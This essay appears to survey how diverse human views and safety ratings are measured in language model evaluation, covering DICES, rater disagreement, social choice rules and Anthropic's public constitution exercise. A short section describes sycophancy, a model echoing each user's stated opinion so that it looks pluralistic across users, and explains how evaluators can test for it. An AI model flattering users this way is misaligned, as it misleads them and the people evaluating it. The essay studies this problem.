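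Critics worry that a model trained to present every view will treat settled facts as matters of opinion. For example, a user might ask a different question about the same herb, "I'm allergic to fresh coriander. Is it safe for me to eat?" The answer is no, however many other people eat it safely. If 95% of people would say that coriander is safe, a model that gave each answer as often as people do would give this user dangerous advice 19 times out of 20. An overview that included "some people think a little is fine" would be almost as bad. The model should take the user's allergy into account, but it shouldn't change its answer because the user hopes a garnish will be harmless.

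Sorensen and colleagues reply that their scheme applies where there is no single correct answer, and that an answer is correct if someone can conclusively verify it or almost everyone agrees with it. This protects the allergic user only if evidence takes priority over popularity. Their definition also counts an answer as reasonable if "significant swaths of the population would agree", and a common misconception about allergies might meet that test. They allow extra restrictions for safety, and suggest that models state how much support each view has.

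Many questions mix facts and values. Whether restaurants should leave coriander off dishes unless customers ask for it depends partly on how many people have allergic reactions to it and partly on how much inconvenience it is fair to impose on everyone else. An evaluator can first check the factual claims for accuracy, then score only the rest of the answer on how well it covers people's differing views.

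### Who decides which views are reasonable?

Whoever lists the views an answer should cover can leave out opinions they dislike. Poole-Dayan and colleagues avoid this by grouping participants according to their votes. People approved of 85% of the statements from their own group and 49% of those from others, which is good evidence that the groups are real.

But voting can produce "views" that hardly anyone holds. On a question about gay conversion therapy, the method found 13 groups. The published scores imply that two groups contained 50 of the 61 participants, so the other 11 had one person each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered the two large groups and got 0.15 on the unweighted score and 0.82 on the weighted one. The unweighted score makes a fairly representative answer look poor, but with the weighted score, a model could ignore a real minority and still score well. Reporting both scores with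 the group sizes lets readers see which problem they are dealing with.

Researchers can also draw views from what people write in public. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) broke comments from about 1,200 Reddit threads into separate claims and measured how many of the resulting opinions each model covered. A peer reviewer objected that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and that the method mostly ignores how common each opinion is. Mundada and colleagues replied that the method also works with other sources of opinion, and agreed to present their results as specific to Reddit. That is a fair answer, but it means we can't tell from their scores whether a model covers the views of the general public.

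### Flattery that looks like adaptation

A model that adapts to its users may be telling them what they want to hear. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that a model can be pluralistic across a population while each user only hears their own beliefs repeated. In the coriander example, if 100 typical adults state their opinion and the model agrees with each of them, it will call coriander delicious 70 times, horrible 20 times and unremarkable 10 times. This could badly mislead an evaluator, because the answers match the population's shares perfectly even though nobody has heard a view other than their own.

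Mundada and colleagues found that models covered fewer views when the prompt revealed what the user believed. Whether this is flattery depends on the question. If someone who finds that coriander tastes of soap asks "Will I like this salad?", the answer should be about that person's taste, and describing other people's would be a distraction. But if the same person asks what people in general think of coriander, the answer should still include the 70% who like it.

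An evaluator can separate the two by changing the user's stated opinion and checking which parts of the answer change. For example, a recipe suggestion should differ for someone who loves coriander and someone who hates it, but the model's estimate of how many people like coriander and its advice about allergies should stay the same.

### When the judges disagree about the answer

Even people who share a view can disagree about whether an answer represents it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues define a view as covered if most of the people who hold it feel represented, but in practice they use the average rating. Suppose ten people dislike coriander, and six of them give an answer 4 out of 5 while the other four give it 1. Most of the group feels represented, but the average is 2.8, so the answer doesn't count as covering their view. The researchers suggest that disagreement of this kind may help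 explain why models so often failed to cover the largest group.

Lowering the cut-off from 4 to values as low as 3.6 didn't change the top three models, though it changed the order of the others somewhat. A harder problem is that each person rated each answer only once, so the data can't separate stable disagreement within a group from rater noise.

Replacing the human judges with an AI model doesn't remove the problem. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict each person's rating of an answer from what the person had written and how they had rated other models' answers. Its typical error was 0.66 points, barely better than the 0.70 from using the person's average rating of the other answers. They report an average correlation of 0.88 between the resulting model rankings and the human ones, but each comparison replaced only one model's human ratings and kept those of the other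 seven, so the rankings were bound to be similar. When all eight models are ranked by their predicted scores, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks first by Gemini's predictions but seventh by people's ratings.

The researchers used the same AI judge to score three newer models on the political questions. Grok-4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.19. Because the judge overestimated Claude's score by 0.10, the 0.02 gap between Grok-4 and GPT-5.1 is weak evidence of a real difference until people rate their answers.

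## Applying the procedure to safety and value ratings

Like the perfume company, a company testing whether its chatbot is safe has to decide whose judgment counts as correct, collect ratings, and estimate how much of the disagreement would persist if people rated again. DICES, one of the datasets used in Google's simulation of raters per item, is good for trying the procedure because few public datasets have so many safety ratings of each conversation.

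### What DICES contains

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes two sets of short conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something undesirable. Other people then judged the safety of the chatbot's last reply.

| | DICES-350 | DICES-990 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 350 | 990 |
| Raters | 123 | 173 |
| Raters' location | United States | United States and India |
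| Raters per conversation | 123 | 60 to 70 |
| Safety questions per conversation | 16 | 24 |
| Raters removed as unreliable | 19 | 13 |

After the removals, the smaller set had 104 raters and 36,400 overall ratings. Just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

Each overall rating comes from one rater's answers to 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. A single "yes" made the overall rating "unsafe". This rule magnifies the effect of mistakes. If a rater who considers a reply safe has a 1% chance of clicking "yes" by mistake on each question, the overall rating will be "unsafe" about 15% of the time. The rule also hides some disagreements. One rater may object to a false medical claim and another to a brand endorsement, but both overall ratings will be "unsafe".

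### Whose judgment is the target?

DICES-350 also has labels from Google's trust and safety experts, who write the guidelines for raters and oversee safety evaluations. The experts and the majority of the crowd disagreed on 34% of the conversations. In 30% the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe", and in 4% the reverse was true. By the experts' standard, a model that always matched the crowd's majority would be right on only 66% of the conversations, and most of its mistakes would be rating unsafe conversations as safe.

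*All that Agrees Is Not Gold* finds patterns in these disagreements, both in the content of the conversations and in the reasons for the ratings. It argues against automatically treating the expert labels as the truth. They are a sensible target for checking whether a reply follows the company's rules, but the crowd's ratings are better evidence of what users would find unsafe.

Even then, the crowd's average isn't a national average, because Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of raters in each of 12 combinations of age and race. This makes groups easier to compare but gives small groups more weight than they have in the population.

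Screening raters may also have changed the result. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) analysed both sets of conversations. Their first check flagged raters who disagreed with others unusually often, gave the same answer repeatedly, or worked unusually fast or slowly. They inspected the flagged raters' answers before removing anyone, but they could still have mistaken a consistent dissenter for a careless rater.

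### The missing repeat ratings

Asking those raters again would help settle the question, but each person in DICES-350 rated each conversation only once. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet distinguish sincere disagreement from mistakes or poor task design. For DICES-990, Google collected ratings in two rounds, and 13 people took part in both, so some of them may have rated the same conversation twice. Homan and colleagues don't analyse any repeated ratings.

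It is still possible to estimate the shared part. Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, randomly divided 112 of the DICES-350 raters into two halves, and the halves' average ratings correlated at 0.95. If ρ is the typical correlation between two individuals, the Spearman–Brown formula gives

0.95 = 56ρ / (1 + 55ρ), so ρ ≈ 0.25.

About 25% of the variation is therefore shared, and the other 75% is an unknown mixture of stable disagreement and noise. This estimate predicts a correlation of 0.71 between the average of three raters and everyone's average, close to the reported 0.72.

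Yes-or-no answers make people look more different than they are, because two people with nearly the same opinion can fall on either side of the line. Homan and colleagues allow for this in their statistical model by assuming a continuous scale from safe to unsafe behind the answers. Their estimates imply that about 32% of the variation on this scale comes from the conversations, 28% from how strict each rater generally is, and 40% from everything else. (These percentages assume that the paper lists the spreads in the same exponential form as its other estimates. Reading them that way gives a total close to the one reported.) With general strictness removed, the shared part is 32/(32 + 40), or 44%, close to the 41% that Arshamian and colleagues found when people ranked odours.

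### Scoring models on DICES

Movva and colleagues had five models rate the conversations from 1 to 5 and compared the ratings with the share of people who said "unsafe". GPT-4's ratings had the highest correlation, 0.61. When the researchers converted those ratings to yes-or-no answers like the raters' own, the correlation was 0.59, compared with 0.51 for the median rater and 0.72 for the average of three raters. Like the Principal Odor Map, GPT-4 predicted the average better than a typical person did but worse than a very small panel.

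These models are old, but the ceiling also applies to newer ones. With 112 raters, a model that gives graded scores could reach a correlation of about 0.99, so rater noise explains almost none of GPT-4's shortfall. Some of the shortfall arose because GPT-4 applied a different standard from the raters. It rated 27 replies safe that most people called unsafe, and in 17 of these the chatbot had given harmless-sounding advice on medical, legal, financial or personal matters. It also rated 21 replies unsafe that most people accepted, mainly because the chatbot had expressed a stereotype or responded neutrally to a hateful remark.

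DICES-350 is well suited to distributional scoring because, with 104 raters, the share who call a reply unsafe has a typical error of at most 5 percentage points. Hu and colleagues included the larger DICES set in SimBench and grouped its raters by country, age, gender or education.

Comparing groups is harder. Homan and colleagues describe a conversation in which the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully offers to wait. Of the 104 raters, 61 called the reply unsafe and 35 called it safe. Among the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. This gap is plausible, given the history of lynching in the United States, but its margin of error is about 27 points. Even if race had no effect on the ratings, chance could produce a gap this wide in as many as six of the 350 conversations.

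Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, propose a more systematic test:

group association = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else.

A value above 1 means that members agree with one another more than with outsiders. To check that the result isn't due to chance, the researchers shuffle the raters' demographic details many times and recalculate the value. They found that groups defined by both race and gender differed, and that White men were more likely than others to call conversations safe. Homan and colleagues found no clear effect of race or gender alone, but South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely.

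Group membership still reveals little about individuals. Movva and colleagues found that raters' agreement with GPT-4 often varied as much within a group as across all raters. GPT-4 also couldn't predict which of two racial groups would find a conversation more unsafe. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) tests an alternative in which a language model reads a rater's earlier answers and writes a short description of that person's values. On DICES, descriptions written by Gemini 1.5 Pro improved predictions of the rater's other answers and were more informative than demographics, but descriptions by two smaller models didn't help.

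### Do safety ratings behave like smell ratings?

Other datasets can partly replace the missing repeat ratings. Gordon and colleagues estimated that about 18% of answers were slips for online comments that 55% to 60% of raters called toxic. By their formula, stable differences between people account for about 41% of the variation in answers to such a comment, and noise accounts for the rest. For the New Yorkers' ratings of odour intensity, stable disagreement made up roughly half of the variation that people didn't share. The comparison is rough because only the toxicity figure includes raters' general tendencies, such as strictness.

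People also waver on moral questions. In 2024 Boerstler and colleagues asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, repeating the same cases in ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial cases, people changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time on average.

Group differences look modest in both odour and safety ratings. Culture explained about 6% of the variation in how people ranked odours. Even in the lynching conversation, which Homan and colleagues chose to illustrate a large gap, race explained about 11% of the variation in Black and White raters' answers. But a small group difference can matter more for safety if the people who object are the ones a reply would harm.

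Instructions seem to affect safety ratings more than smell ratings. A name can change how pleasant a smell seems, but guidelines can't make someone without a working receptor smell violets. In 2022 Röttger and colleagues had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.20 in the group that followed their own opinions, 0.15 in the group given a short definition, and 0.78 in the group given detailed guidelines.

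### Where the comparison fails

An unsafe reply may hurt someone who never used the chatbot, whereas someone who dislikes a perfume can usually avoid it. DICES raters had to consider harm to other people and to animals. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues analysed 5,372 comments that raters wrote about the safety of AI-generated images. The raters' reasons went beyond the developers' predefined categories, and many thought more about harm to others than to themselves.

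One reply is that tastes also affect other people. The US Food and Drug Administration can act against peanut butter that averages 30 or more insect fragments per 100 grams, although it considers such defects harmless to health. This limit is a public standard for how much disgust people should have to tolerate. Wearing perfume can also affect people who share the same air. In 2010 Detroit paid $100,000 to settle a claim by a city employee who said a colleague's perfume made it hard to breathe, and agreed to ask staff not to wear scented products.

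The reply is right that what matters is whether people can choose separately, not whether the judgment is about smell or morals. A swear word in a private chat may affect only the user, while a scent in a hotel lobby affects everyone there. But the comparison fails in other ways.

People can give reasons for their moral views and change those views in response to arguments. In an experiment that Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer reported in 2020, over 1,000 students studied either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of charity. Afterwards, 43% of the first group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the second. The students could also watch a video, so the arguments may not have caused all of the difference. If a rater's view changed like this between repeat ratings, the change would count as noise, as learning would.

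When their ratings decide what everyone gets, raters also have more reason to answer strategically, as voters can under the Borda count. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, imagine three people rating a chatbot's reply from 0 to 10. Two give it 6, and the third thinks it deserves 3, so honest ratings would average 5. By answering 0, the third person can pull the average down to 4, which is closer to 3. The median is 6 either way, so using it removes this incentive.

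Some safety disputes depend on facts, as the question about the coriander allergy did. For one DICES question, raters judge whether a reply contains claims that are demonstrably false or outdated. Evidence can settle this even when raters disagree.

### Three ways to set a standard

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should combine people's views by an explicit rule from social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions. Like proponents of jury learning, they start from the fact that existing methods already combine people's views, but not openly. They expect a deliberate method to be fairer, to miss fewer problems because more kinds of people take part, and to win wider acceptance. In one version of their proposal, several people rank the possible replies to each prompt, a stated rule merges the rankings, and the developer trains the model on the result.

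Their own example shows how much depends on the rule. Twenty-three people rank three options, which could be three replies to the same question.

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Under the Borda count, C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first choices, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares every pair of options. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, so the results form a cycle. The rule drops the narrowest result, A's win over B, so B comes first.

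No rule avoids every problem. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, only a dictatorship can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting two modest conditions: the group must prefer A to B if everyone does, and its ranking of A and B must not depend on how people rank C. A developer therefore has to decide which flaws matter most. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that a rule for chatbots should not let near-copies of an option change the result, since many possible replies are almost identical. The Borda count does badly on this test. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys later work proving when training methods violate such conditions.

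A second position is that an accountable organisation should set one standard and measure whether the model complies with it. OpenAI does something close to this with its Model Spec, first published in 2024, which states how its models should behave and which evaluators can check answers against. The best argument for a single standard is that it gives everyone the same protection, including groups too small to win a vote, and makes a named organisation answerable for the rules. It also makes compliance easier to measure, as the high agreement under Röttger and colleagues' detailed guidelines suggests. But raters can agree on how to apply a bad rule, and a company's users have no vote on its policy. In 2025 OpenAI compared the Model Spec with the views of over 1,000 people from several countries and adopted some changes, but the company decided which ones.

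The third position is to preserve several standards. Sorensen and colleagues describe kinds of pluralism that offer ways to do this, and Aroyo and colleagues designed DICES so that evaluations could account for diverse perspectives. The best argument for this position is that a single standard needlessly overrides people's preferences when their choices affect nobody else. For example, an adult who writes horror fiction and a teacher preparing a lesson can reasonably want different limits on violence. In 2024, Kirk and colleagues argued for personalising models within bounds, so that users could adjust some behaviour but not remove protections against serious harm.

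Conitzer and colleagues consider building separate AI systems for different groups, but point out that this could divide people unnecessarily and that systems with different goals might come into conflict. Separate standards also can't settle cases where a reply that one user wants would harm somebody else. The positions are easiest to defend when combined, with a common minimum where others could get hurt and more choice elsewhere. People will still disagree about where to set the minimum, and someone has to decide by a vote or a policy.

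### A developer's attempt to ask the public

Anthropic tried a version of the first approach in 2023 with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. The company trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a list of written principles, and wanted to see what principles the public would choose. About 1,000 Americans used Polis, an online platform, to propose 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals.

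Polis sorts people into groups that vote alike and calculates how well each statement does across the groups:

score = product over groups of (members who agree + 1) / (members who voted + 2).

With two large groups, a statement supported by 60% of each group scores about 0.36. A statement supported by 90% of one group and 30% of the other scores about 0.27, even though its average support across the groups is also 60%. The rule favours statements with support in every group.

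The resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half and emphasized objectivity and accessibility more. Anthropic trained one experimental model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on a standard test. Because of the exercise, Anthropic added a principle about respecting disability rights to the constitution for Claude 3 in 2024.

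The exercise showed that a developer can turn public votes into a working model, but it mostly avoided the hardest disagreements. The two groups of voters split over a statement that an AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, and the public constitution left it out. The model still has to answer users who ask about such issues. The participants were also all American, although people use Claude in many other countries.

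### Why counting opinions doesn't settle what a model should do

Hume observed that writers often slide from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. It is easy to do the same with safety ratings. "59% of raters called this reply unsafe" is a fact about the raters. To conclude that the chatbot shouldn't give the reply, a developer also needs a principle, such as that a majority should decide, or that a reply is unacceptable if it seriously harms even a few people. Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant make a related point in *There are no solutions, only trade-offs*, that there is no clear ground truth about what a language model should do.

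The percentage also depends on who is on the panel, as in jury learning. If a panel for the lynching conversation had only Black and White raters, in the proportions of the US population, we would expect about 42% to call the reply unsafe. With equal numbers from each group, we would expect 53%. Repeat ratings would make both percentages more accurate, but they can't show which panel is right.
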